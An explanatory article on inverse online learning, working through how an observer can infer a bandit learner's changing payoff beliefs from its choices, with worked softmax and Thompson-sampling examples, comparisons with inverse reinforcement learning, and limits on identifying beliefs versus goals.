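# Inferring What a Learning Agent Believes About Its Options from the Choices It Makes

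## The learner, the observer and what each of them sees

Inverse online learning means inferring, from a record of an agent's choices, what the agent believed about its options while it was still learning about them. "Online" means that the agent learns with each decision it makes, instead of finishing its training before it acts. "Inverse" means that the inference goes from the agent's actions back to its beliefs, whereas most research on learning agents is about how an agent should act when given a problem. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) named the problem in *Inverse Online Learning* and applied it to doctors deciding whether to accept donated livers for their patients.

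Every version of the problem has a learner and an observer. The learner chooses among options without yet knowing what they yield, and the observer studies those choices to work out what the learner believed. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) uses the example of a casino where you watch a friend play the slot machines but can't see what the machines pay. Each machine has a true payoff, which is the average it yields in the long run. Your friend doesn't know the true payoffs, and decides where to put the next coin using a payoff belief for each machine, which is a current estimate that may be badly off.

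### Bandits, with and without context

The standard model of such a learner is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner does not know these distributions and aims to maximize its total reward. The original application was medical trials, with treatments as the arms and the patient's health as the reward. The model also fits a website choosing which headline to show, with clicks as the reward.

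Pulling an arm shows the learner that arm's reward and nothing about the others. Slivkins calls this bandit feedback. Some repeated choices reveal more. Someone who puts a dollar into one stock each morning can look up in the evening how all the other stocks did (full feedback). A shop that makes a sale at one price knows it would also have sold at any lower price (partial feedback). An observer needs to know which case applies, because a learner with full feedback can change its mind about an option it has never chosen.

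In most practical settings the cases differ from round to round, and the learner can see some of the differences before it chooses. What it sees is called the context, and the problem is called a contextual bandit. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes each round in three steps: the algorithm sees the current user and the available articles, picks an article and observes whether the user clicks, then improves its way of picking. On a Yahoo dataset of over 33 million events, this algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that ignored context. There is no longer a single best arm, since an article about music players may interest a teenager but not a pensioner. The learner instead needs a policy, a rule that assigns a choice to every context. The belief that matters is then the perceived effect, which is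 how much better the learner thinks one option would do than another in the case at hand.

### The learner's loop

Every round of learning goes through the same loop. A context arrives. The learner forms a payoff belief for each option in that context. Its choice rule turns those beliefs into a choice, or into a probability for each possible choice. Feedback comes back, and the update rule combines it with the old belief to make the next one. If b is the belief, x the context, a the choice and r the feedback in round t, the whole loop fits into two lines:

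a(t) follows from the choice rule applied to b(t) and x(t)

b(t+1) = update rule applied to b(t), x(t), a(t) and r(t)

Running it from the first round to the last produces a belief path, and this path is what the observer is after.

The learner doesn't have to be good at learning. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) defines the update rule so loosely that it may be partly random. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar cite evidence that people starting a new task give rare events too much weight, then neglect them when they don't occur. Such a learner may never learn the true payoffs, however long it continues.

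### Four choice rules

A *greedy* learner always takes the option it believes has the highest payoff. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains how such a learner gets stuck. Suppose three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the learner happens to start with the third and succeeds twice. Its beliefs about the other two are still at one half, so it keeps choosing the third. With more experience, its belief about the third option falls to 0.7, which is correct but still higher than one half. The learner therefore never tries the two better options, and its beliefs about them stay wrong.

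A *softmax* learner can choose any option but is more likely to choose those it believes are better. The probability of choosing option i is proportional to e raised to the power s × b(i), where b(i) is the payoff belief and s is the choice sensitivity. The learner chooses all options with equal probability when s = 0, and approaches greedy choice, always picking the option it believes is best, as s increases. Many papers write the formula with a temperature, which is 1/s.

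A learner that uses an *upper confidence bound* estimates each option's value, adds a bonus equal to the estimate's margin of error, and takes the option with the highest sum. A rarely tried option has a wide margin, so the learner can choose it over an option with a better estimate. Trying the option narrows the margin and so reduces the bonus.

*Thompson sampling* dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. The learner keeps a distribution of plausible payoffs for each option, draws one value at random from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. It therefore picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. Russo and colleagues give the example of a learner that has seen 600 successes in 1,000 trials of one option, 400 in 1,000 of a second, and 2 in 5 of a third. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 0.82,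 0 and 0.18. The third option has a lower success rate than the first, but five trials are too few to rule it out.

Exploring means accepting a worse expected payoff now in exchange for information. Greedy learners never do it. Learners with an upper confidence bound do, and so in effect do Thompson samplers, which sometimes pass over the option with the best estimate for one that might still prove best, but hardly ever for one the evidence has ruled out. A softmax learner also often takes the option it thinks worse. The psychological literature calls this "random exploration", and the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* contrasts it with "directed exploration", which takes the uncertainty of each estimate into account. Softmax's "random exploration" is better described as noise, though the learner sometimes learns from it, because it does not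 depend on how much there is left to learn. After ten thousand pulls of each arm, a softmax learner takes the option it thinks worse just as often as a newcomer with the same estimates.

A model can also combine these rules. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* predicts people's choices by computing upper confidence bounds and passing them through a softmax. In a brain-imaging experiment, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, had 31 people choose repeatedly between two options, each labelled as safe (always the same reward) or risky (a variable reward around a fixed average). Someone who uses an upper confidence bound should lean towards the risky option when a safe and a risky option look equally good. A Thompson sampler should choose less consistently when both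 options are risky. Participants clearly leaned towards the risky option. The drop in consistency was weak in the direct comparison (p = 0.07), but an analysis of individual choices detected it, and a mixture of both rules fitted better than either rule alone. Unlike many observers, these researchers knew every reward, and they calculated the participants' beliefs by assuming ideal updating.

What the observer can infer from a choice depends heavily on whether the learner explores. If a greedy learner picks B over A, it thought B at least as good as A, but an exploring learner may have picked B despite thinking it worse, because it knew less about B. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar assume that the learner does not explore, arguing that a doctor does not knowingly choose the worse treatment. Hüyük and colleagues, who also study liver transplants, allow the learner to explore.

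### A small example, forwards and backwards

In a simple example, a learner chooses between two options, A and B, that each pay either 0 or 1. Its payoff belief for each option is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), which is the average success rate that Bayes' rule gives if the learner starts out thinking every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Before any trial, both beliefs are 1/2. The learner tries A, and A succeeds. The belief in A rises to 2/3, while the belief in B stays at 1/2. A softmax learner with a sensitivity of 3 multiplies the difference between these beliefs, 1/6, by 3 to get 0.5, so it chooses A again with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62. If it chooses A again and A fails, the belief in A falls to (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/2. Both beliefs are then equal, so the learner is equally likely to choose A or B next.

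The two beliefs are level, but two trials stand behind the one and none behind the other. Softmax and greedy learners take no notice of that. The other two rules do use the uncertainty, although in Thompson sampling it happens to cancel out at this point:

| Choice rule | Chance of A after one success on A | Chance of A after a success and a failure on A |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | tie |
| Softmax, sensitivity 3 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
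| Upper confidence bound, bonus of one standard deviation | 1 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.67 | 0.5 |

An observer of the same example has the reverse problem. The observer knows that the learner chose A, then A again, then B, and wants to know what the learner believed before the third choice.

An observer who has the outcomes and knows the update rule can calculate the learner's beliefs directly. Usually, though, the update rule is part of what the observer wants to find out. A second learner might move its belief halfway towards the latest result instead of counting successes. After the same success and failure, its belief in A goes from 1/2 to 3/4 to 3/8, so a softmax with sensitivity 3 gives A a probability of about 0.41, compared with 0.5 for the first learner. A single choice of B is weak evidence about which learner made it. The observer would need somewhat more than a hundred repetitions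 of the same situation before the gap between 0.41 and 0.5 reached two standard errors.

Without the outcomes, the observer can no longer calculate the learner's beliefs exactly. Suppose the observer knows both rules, sees that the learner's first two choices were both A, and starts from the same even expectations as the learner. If the first pull paid, the softmax learner then put A's chance of paying at 2/3 and repeated A with probability 0.62. If the first pull failed, the learner put that chance at 1/3 and repeated A with probability 0.38. The repeat therefore raises the probability that the first pull paid only from 50% to 62%, and the observer's best guess at the learner's belief only from 0.50 to 0.54. This inference also depends on knowing the sensitivity, since a sensitivity of 1 and a believed difference of 1/2 would have produced the same 0.62. Longer records provide more evidence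 but also allow more possible outcomes. Ten pulls of A allow 1,024 sequences of outcomes, although the counting rule reduces these to eleven possible beliefs.

A greedy learner would have been far easier to read. In this example it repeats A after a success and moves to B after a failure, so its second choice fully reveals the first outcome. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019; the 2022 paper is by Alex Chan) makes the same observation about win-stay-lose-shift, in which the learner stays with an arm that has just given a reward and leaves one that has not. How much an agent's choices reveal is a separate matter from how well it learns. Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor way to play, since the learner keeps abandoning good arms after every unlucky pull, but if rewards are 0 or 1, an observer who knows the rule can infer each reward from whether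 the learner repeats its choice.

### Three kinds of record

How hard the observer's task is depends first of all on what the record contains.

The fullest records contain contexts, choices and outcomes. For each liver offer, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar have the state of the organ and of the patient, the decision to accept or decline, and how long the patient survived. They must still assume that the recorded context contains exactly what the doctors knew, and they acknowledge that nobody can normally check this.

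A second kind of dataset contains only contexts and choices. Hüyük and colleagues use this kind, also drawn from American liver-transplant data. The source data also include survival times, which they use to build a simulated environment for testing their method. They leave outcomes out of the inference because they regard the reward as internal to the decision-maker, meaning that the clinician determines what counts as a good result. An observer may therefore have outcome data and still doubt that the learner learned from those outcomes. Timing adds to the doubt, since a patient's survival time becomes known only long after the decision. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar reply that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision, which doctors do hear about early. Early feedback is plausible for deaths, but less so for the difference between five and ten years of survival.

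The simplest kind of record contains only the learner's choices. In a plain bandit, this leaves out no context, because every round presents the same case. In other settings the missing context is a serious problem. An observer who sees a doctor accept one liver and decline the next, but knows nothing about either organ, cannot tell whether the doctor's opinion changed or the livers differed. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Petriconi and colleagues both use only choices from plain bandits, and make up for the missing information with an assumption. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the observer knows the learner's strategy, while Petriconi and colleagues assume that the observer can estimate the probability of each choice as well as see the choice itself.

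Inferring beliefs from choices alone is therefore harder than the problem Chan, Curth and van der Schaar solved when they coined the term "inverse online learning", because their method also uses the outcome of every past decision. The two harder versions, which leave out outcomes, come from the papers before and after theirs.

Work on the inverse problem is recent, whereas the forward problem has been studied since 1933 and is the subject of several textbooks. In January 2019, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the inverse bandit problem, in which the goal is to recover the true payoffs. Hüyük and colleagues circulated inverse contextual bandits in July 2021, ahead of the 2022 conference version, and sought to recover the path of the learner's beliefs. *Inverse Online Learning* followed in March 2022. In November 2025, *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under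 Bandits* described the inverse problem as comparatively neglected and named Hüyük and colleagues as the only ones known to have tackled it directly, which overlooks the 2019 paper. In October 2026, Petriconi and colleagues showed how to recover a bandit learner's believed payoff differences directly from its choice probabilities, without any rewards.

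## How this differs from inferring a reward from optimal behaviour

Most methods for reasoning backwards from behaviour assume the agent has nothing left to learn. The main one is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the algorithm looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour, which helps when a goal is hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear what reward to program.

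### The premise of optimal behaviour

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. The agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. The observer knows the dynamics and has a record of the agent's states and actions. In an early method, which Hüyük and colleagues write out, the observer looks for the reward function R that minimizes

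(the most reward any behaviour could earn under R) − (the reward the observed behaviour earns under R)

If the difference is zero, the observed behaviour is optimal for R. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so every method needs a further rule for choosing among them.

People make mistakes even at tasks they know well, so later methods allow for noise. These methods apply the softmax rule to Q(s, a), the total present and future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Good actions are then likely, and mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. In a bandit, the agent has no later states to plan for, so Q is the true payoff. A learner would use its belief about the payoff instead.

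Rawat and Rust explain two ways to interpret the noise in the agent's choices. Some machine-learning researchers treat it as error, meaning the agent tries to pick the best action and sometimes fails. Economists, who independently developed almost the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice, treat it as passing preferences that the agent feels but the observer cannot see, so under their interpretation the agent never makes a mistake.

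Both readings assume that the reward function stays the same and that the agent knows what its actions lead to. Economists call this knowledge "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. It is also very common. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) write in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that the vast majority of work on imitation and reward learning assumes demonstrators who are ideal or close to it, so the observer can infer only a single utility function. Even counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning, which uses outcome data, takes the decision-maker's perceived effects to be the true ones, as Chan, Curth and van der Schaar point out.

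### Why a learner's mistakes are not noise

Inferring a reward from optimal behaviour assumes that the agent knows what its options yield, which is false for a learner. The assumption of a fixed reward function can still hold, because a learner may want the same thing in its last round as in its first.

Softmax noise is independent in each round. An agent that picks the worse option 30% of the time is as likely to do so in round 1,000 as in round 1, whatever happened in between. A learner's mistakes share a cause, its current belief, so they come in runs. They also depend on its history, so two learners with the same objective and the same options can make opposite mistakes because one had a lucky start with A and the other with B. The mistakes usually become rarer with experience.

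A learner with a wrong belief can choose the worse of two options nearly every time. Adding more noise to a model that assumes the agent knows the true payoffs cannot reproduce this, because a softmax agent with that knowledge chooses the worse option at most half the time, however low its choice sensitivity.

In an extreme case, Russo and colleagues' greedy learner gets stuck on the worst of its three options. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour will conclude that this option is the best and will become more confident with each further round.

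### What a pooled fit reports

Suppose a softmax learner with a sensitivity of 1 chooses between A and B for 100 rounds. It picks A in 25 of the first 50 rounds (50%) and in 45 of the last 50 (90%). With two options, the softmax rule is easy to invert. If p is the probability of choosing A and s is the sensitivity, then

believed gap between A and B = ln(p / (1 − p)) / s

For simplicity, we assume the learner's beliefs are constant within each half. In the first half, the believed gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the learner saw no difference between the options. In the second half, it is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

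An observer who assumes an agent with fixed payoffs fits one gap to the whole record. The learner chose A in 70 of 100 rounds, so the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The learner never believed the gap was this size. The estimate is also below the average of the learner's two beliefs, which is 1.1, because equal steps in probability do not correspond to equal steps in belief. Raising the probability of choosing A from 50% to 70% takes a gap of 0.85, while raising it from 70% to 90% takes another 1.35.

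The pooled fit also ignores the order of the choices. It would give 0.85 for a learner that started at 90% and fell to 50%, or for one whose 70 choices of A followed no pattern. An observer who uses the order can see that something changed, since this record is about 26,000 times more probable if the chance of A rose from 50% to 90% than if it was 70% throughout.

The true gap doesn't have to be either 0.85 or 2.2. If A's reward is really 1 higher than B's, a lucky run on A could have led the learner to believe the gap was 2.2. If A's reward is 4 higher, the learner's estimate may still have been rising toward 4. B could even be the better option.

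### Three targets

For an agent that already knows its options, beliefs and true payoffs are the same, and an observer who infers one has the other. For a learner they differ, and the observer has to decide what to look for:

| Target | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| True payoff | How much better is A really? | Unknown |
| Belief path | How much better did the learner think A was, and when? | 0 in the first half, about 2.2 in the second |
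| Policy | How often does the learner choose A? | 50% in the first half, 90% in the second |

Imitation learning aims to recover the policy, so it copies behaviour without explaining it. It does not require the behaviour to be optimal, and it reproduces the learner's mistakes. It can still go wrong if it pools the learner's early and late choices. In the example, a copy that chooses A 70% of the time does not match the learner in either half.

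An agent's policy is enough to predict what it will do next if conditions stay the same, but an observer usually needs to know more to predict what it will do under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. The taxes had hardly varied, so past behaviour alone could not show how people would respond to a cut. The researchers inferred what car buyers wanted and simulated their choices under other tax rates. To simulate learners this way, an observer also needs to know their beliefs, because they will respond to what they think a change will do.

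Hüyük and colleagues distinguish what an agent "ought to be" optimizing from what it "appears to be" optimizing. In their model of organ allocation, a reward is a weighted sum of facts about the organ and the patient. One set of weights describes the true reward, which the clinician ought to optimize. A second set describes what the clinician currently believes the reward to be, which is what the clinician appears to optimize, and it can change from one decision to the next. "Ought" refers to the weights the clinician would use if there were nothing left to learn, given what the clinician counts as a good result, and has no moral meaning here.

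Someone writing a new guideline would want the true weights, while someone checking whether an old guideline worked needs the believed ones. Hüyük and colleagues imagine a guideline that tells clinicians who had relied on feature C to rely on A and B instead. If the inferred weights show that A became important and B did not, the policymakers know to revise the part about B. They could not have learned this from the true weights, which do not depend on what clinicians do. The inferred weights describe how clinicians effectively behave, and Hüyük and colleagues do not claim that they reveal anyone's real intentions.

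### Beliefs that are wrong but fixed

Some methods allow the agent to be wrong but still assume that it has stopped learning. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world, such as a driver who skids on ice. Their actions look poor in the real world but would be close to optimal if the world worked as they imagine. These beliefs are about the dynamics, meaning where each action leads, and not directly about payoffs.

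The method turns inverse reinforcement learning around. Both use the same relationship:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [reward + γ × V(next state)]

Here V is the value of being in a state, and γ discounts later rewards. The expectation depends on where the agent thinks action a will lead. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses the real dynamics and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues give people tasks whose rewards are known and solve for the dynamics the person seems to have in mind. They search for the imagined dynamics and Q values that make the observed actions most probable, with a penalty wherever the two sides of the equation disagree. They can then use the imagined dynamics to infer what the person wants in a new task.

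Observing a person on one task is not enough to infer what they believe their actions do. If they always head for the same target, their choices fit equally well with a belief that every action leads straight to it. Tasks with different targets rule this out, because a single set of imagined dynamics has to account for all of them. Reddy and colleagues also found that it was usually too difficult to learn the right dynamics without known rewards. In a study of professional tennis players that Rawat and Rust cite, the researchers could likewise infer what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction because they could safely assume that servers want to win the game.

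Reddy and colleagues simulated a user on a 7-by-7 grid who was wrong about what the buttons did. The "left" button, for instance, moved the user down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, learned the wrong rewards. It learned accurate rewards when the researchers gave it the user's beliefs about what each button did. A method that tried to learn the rewards and those beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

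They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known rewards. The unassisted players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the dynamics of a slower game best explained their actions. The assistance estimated where the player expected an action to lead, then carried out the action that would actually lead there.

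Assisted players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 109.58 and 126.33, both p < 0.0001). Their average speed fell by 30%, and they switched between thrusters more quickly, making 84 actions per minute compared with 18 without assistance. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

These results are good evidence that the assistance helped. They are weaker evidence about what the players believed, because a slower spacecraft would also help someone who understood the physics but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with, and so use a simpler version.

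The method also assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same throughout. Reddy and colleagues think this is reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. But they expected the players to improve during the experiment, so they varied the order of the assisted and unassisted rounds to keep practice from distorting the comparison. Varying the order does not protect the inferred beliefs. If a player's understanding improved over the unassisted rounds, one set of dynamics fitted to all those rounds has the same problem as the 0.85 in the example above.

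### When the older premise is good enough

Assuming fixed payoffs makes the estimates more precise, because the observer has fewer quantities to estimate and can use every choice in the record. In the example, the pooled gap of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.22, while the gap for the last 50 rounds has a standard error of about 0.47. The observer also doesn't need to assume anything about how the agent learns, so there is no risk of assuming the wrong thing.

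Once learning has finished, the early rounds matter less and less. If the learner in the example goes on choosing A 90% of the time, the pooled gap rises from 0.85 after 100 rounds to 1.99 after 1,000 and 2.18 after 10,000, close to the learner's believed gap of 2.2. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind: if a softmax learner's beliefs approach the true payoffs quickly enough, its pooled choices approach those of an agent that knew the payoffs all along.

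Experienced people are therefore good subjects for inverse reinforcement learning. Taxi drivers, for example, presumably have little left to learn about their city. Rawat and Rust report that an early version of the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data held back for testing.

But a learner can stop learning while its belief is still wrong, as Russo and colleagues' greedy learner does. A pooled fit to a long record then recovers the belief the learner settled on, and the observer will mistake that belief for the true payoff.

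### Cutting the record into intervals

The observer can partly fix this by cutting the record into intervals and fitting each one separately, as if a different optimal agent had acted in each. In the example, a single cut after round 50 gives exactly the right answer, but the observer would have to know where to cut. Most learners also change their beliefs gradually, so intervals with enough choices for a good fit still mix different beliefs.

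Ten intervals of ten rounds each would already be too short. If the learner's true probability of picking A is 90%, the standard error of each fitted gap is about 1.05, almost half the gap itself. The learner also has a 35% chance of picking A in all ten rounds, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite. With only one round per interval, the best-fitting gap is always infinite.

Fitting each interval separately wastes information, because what a learner believed in round 40 is a good guide to what it believed in round 41. In most of the simulations that Hüyük and colleagues ran, separate fits recovered the beliefs less accurately than a single fit to the whole record that ignored the changes, even when an algorithm chose where to divide the record. Dividing it did help in a simulation where the decision-maker switched abruptly to a new policy and later switched back, because beliefs were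 constant between the switches. For gradual learning, Hüyük and colleagues' own methods link each belief to the one before it, either through an update rule or by assuming that beliefs move in small steps, so each choice also helps to estimate the beliefs in nearby rounds.

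## What choices can and cannot determine about beliefs and goals

Linking each belief to the one before it lets an observer infer more from a short record of choices, but even an endless record would leave some questions about the learner unanswered. A quantity is identifiable if, given the observer's assumptions, unlimited data of the kind available would leave only one possible value for it. If two values predict exactly the same data, an observer cannot distinguish them by collecting more of it.

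The most an observer can learn from choices is the exact probability of each choice in each context and after each history. To find out what is identifiable, we can therefore assume the observer knows all these probabilities and ask whether two different learners could share them.

### Shifting and scaling

Suppose a doctor either gives a treatment (option 1) or withholds it. Under the softmax rule,

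P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Here t is the perceived effect of the treatment, a is the choice sensitivity, and b is a threshold, which is how large the effect must be before the doctor favours treating. The threshold might reflect the price or the side effects. Turning the formula around gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(t − b)

The left side is called the log-odds, and the observer can calculate it from the choices. The right side contains three unknowns, and many combinations of them give the same result:

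| Doctor | a | t (years of life) | b (years of life) | a(t − b) | P(choose 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Two years subtracted from t and b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| t and b doubled, a halved | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| All three signs reversed | −1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 |

Adding the same constant to t and b does not change the agent's choices, and neither does multiplying both by a number c and dividing a by c. A doctor who thinks the treatment adds three years and requires at least two therefore acts exactly like one who thinks it adds one year and requires none.

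The doctor in the last row thinks the treatment shortens life and tends to choose whatever seems worse. Observers rule out such cases by assuming that a is positive, meaning that the learner is trying to do well. This assumption is usually safe, but it is not inferred from the choices.

If a is positive, the observer can at least tell whether the perceived effect is above the threshold, because the doctor treats more than half the time when it is. If a and b are also the same for every patient, the observer can compare differences in perceived effect. For example, if the log-odds for three patients are 1, 2 and 4, the doctor sees twice as big a difference between the second and third patients as between the first and second. The observer still can't tell whether these differences are days or years.

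A change in the log-odds over time is also ambiguous. If they rise from 1 to 2, the doctor may have come to think better of the treatment. But the treatment may also have become cheaper, which lowers b, or the doctor may hold the same belief and act on it more consistently, which raises a. Likewise, two doctors with log-odds of 1 and 2 may agree about the treatment and differ only in sensitivity.

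### Belief or value

The perceived effect can combine a belief with a goal. Suppose it equals the believed gain in the chance of success multiplied by how much the doctor values success. A doctor who believes the treatment adds 0.2 to the chance of success and values success at 5 then makes the same choices as a doctor who believes it adds 0.5 and values success at 2, because the perceived effect is 1 for both.

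The difference matters once the doctors get new information. If both have a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 1, each treats half the time. Suppose a trial then shows that the gain is 0.5, and both accept the result. The doctor who had believed 0.2 now has a perceived effect of 2.5 and treats 82% of the time. The other already believed 0.5 and still treats half the time. If a subsidy had instead cut the threshold from 1 to 0, both would have treated 73% of the time. An observer who cannot tell the two doctors apart can therefore predict the effect of the subsidy, but not the effect of the trial.

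### When money is worth more in some outcomes than in others

Decision theorists know a general form of this problem as state-dependent utility. In 1954 Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's choices among bets yield a single set of probabilities. In his theory, a bet is worth the sum, over all possible states of the world, of

probability of the state × utility of what the bet pays in that state

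The method assumes that a given payment has the same utility in every state. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) shows what happens without this assumption, using a case that Robert Aumann sketched in letters to Savage. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

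Suppose Mr Smith thinks success and failure are equally likely, but money would be worth only half as much to him if his wife died. A bet on success that pays 100 is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and a bet on failure that pays the same is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He bets the same way as someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks the chance of success is two thirds. His bets are also consistent with a 90% chance of success, if money would be worth 4.5 times as much to him if she died. For any probabilities, some set of utilities gives the same choices, because his choices determine only the product of probability and utility.

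The decision theorist could not tell from these bets that anything was wrong. In two of Baccelli's own examples, however, the bets do look odd. In one, Mr Smith would become more cautious after his wife's death, so that a sum x would be worth only √x to him. He again thinks she is as likely to die as to survive. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she survives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.9). His bets therefore rank the same two events differently depending on the stakes. In the other example, he would renounce the world after her death and regard money as a burden, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, as if he thought her death were less likely.

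Most of the proposed remedies require more than choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) also uses what the person would prefer if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* shows that this does not guarantee a unique answer, because the hypothetical probabilities are arbitrary, but that an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler) accepts that many probabilities fit and gives an economic reason for selecting one of them. The observer can then use that probability, though it need not match what the person believes.

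Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that choices cannot reveal. Nobody can offer Mr Smith different odds on his wife's life, so he can only say what he would prefer. This conclusion applies to people who maximize expected utility. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, proves that choices often do identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if people depart from expected utility because they are unsure of the odds. An observer who relies on this result has to be confident that the person departs from expected utility for that reason.

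### What learning adds

A learner's beliefs change as feedback comes in, while its values may stay the same. An observer who sees the feedback can use this. Suppose the learner updates by the rule

new belief = old belief + α × (reward − old belief)

where α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the gap that the learner closes each time. Both options start with a belief of 0. The learner tries A twice, and each time receives a reward that is worth R to it. Its belief in A is αR after the first reward and αR(2 − α) after the second. The log-odds of choosing A are these beliefs multiplied by the sensitivity a, so the second log-odds divided by the first is

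aαR(2 − α) / (aαR) = 2 − α

Both a and R have cancelled out. If learners with this history choose A 65% of the time after the first reward and 71% after the second, the log-odds of choosing A are about 0.6 and 0.9. The ratio of the second to the first is 1.5, so the learning rate is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, learners would have chosen A 76% of the time after the second reward.

The observer can then work out that aR is 1.2, but not what a and R are separately. The reward could be worth 1 to a learner with a sensitivity of 1.2, or 10 to a learner with a sensitivity of 0.12. By using rewards of different sizes, the observer can find out how much the learner values one compared with another, but not the overall scale.

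Learning can also help separate belief from value. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 0 sees the result of every treatment and eventually learns that the true gain in the chance of success is 0.5. If the log-odds of treating settle at 1, then sensitivity times value must be 2. Log-odds of 0.4 at the start therefore mean the doctor first believed the gain was 0.2. This works only if the doctor's values and sensitivity stayed the same and the final belief was correct, which it would not be for a learner who had stopped trying an option too soon.

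The observer can learn much less from the speed of change when the feedback is hidden. Suppose the observer knows the sensitivity and can work out that a learner's belief in A rose from 0.5 to 0.6 after choosing it. The rise could come from a reward of 0.7 with a learning rate of 0.5, or from a reward of 1.5 with a learning rate of 0.1. For any belief path and any learning rate above zero, some sequence of rewards produces that path. Knowing which rewards are possible helps a great deal. If A's reward is always 0 or 1, it must have been 1 here, and the learning rate must be 0.2, unless the learner reacts differently to good and bad news.

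### Why any behaviour fits any goal

So far the observer has known the form of the learner's choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes every bias, false belief and memory lapse. For a learner, it would include the starting beliefs, the update rule and the choice rule. The observer knows what the person would do in every situation and tries to recover the planner and the reward function from that behaviour.

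Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. An assistant that knows only a person's behaviour also has no safe way to serve them. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible.

The natural reply is that such a planner is absurd and that the observer should look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

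- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the action they want least.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. The correct explanation cannot be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function also generates the behaviour.

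Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do the reversed reward function and a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward function it is given. The doctor with a sensitivity of −1 in the table above is an example. The two reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program.

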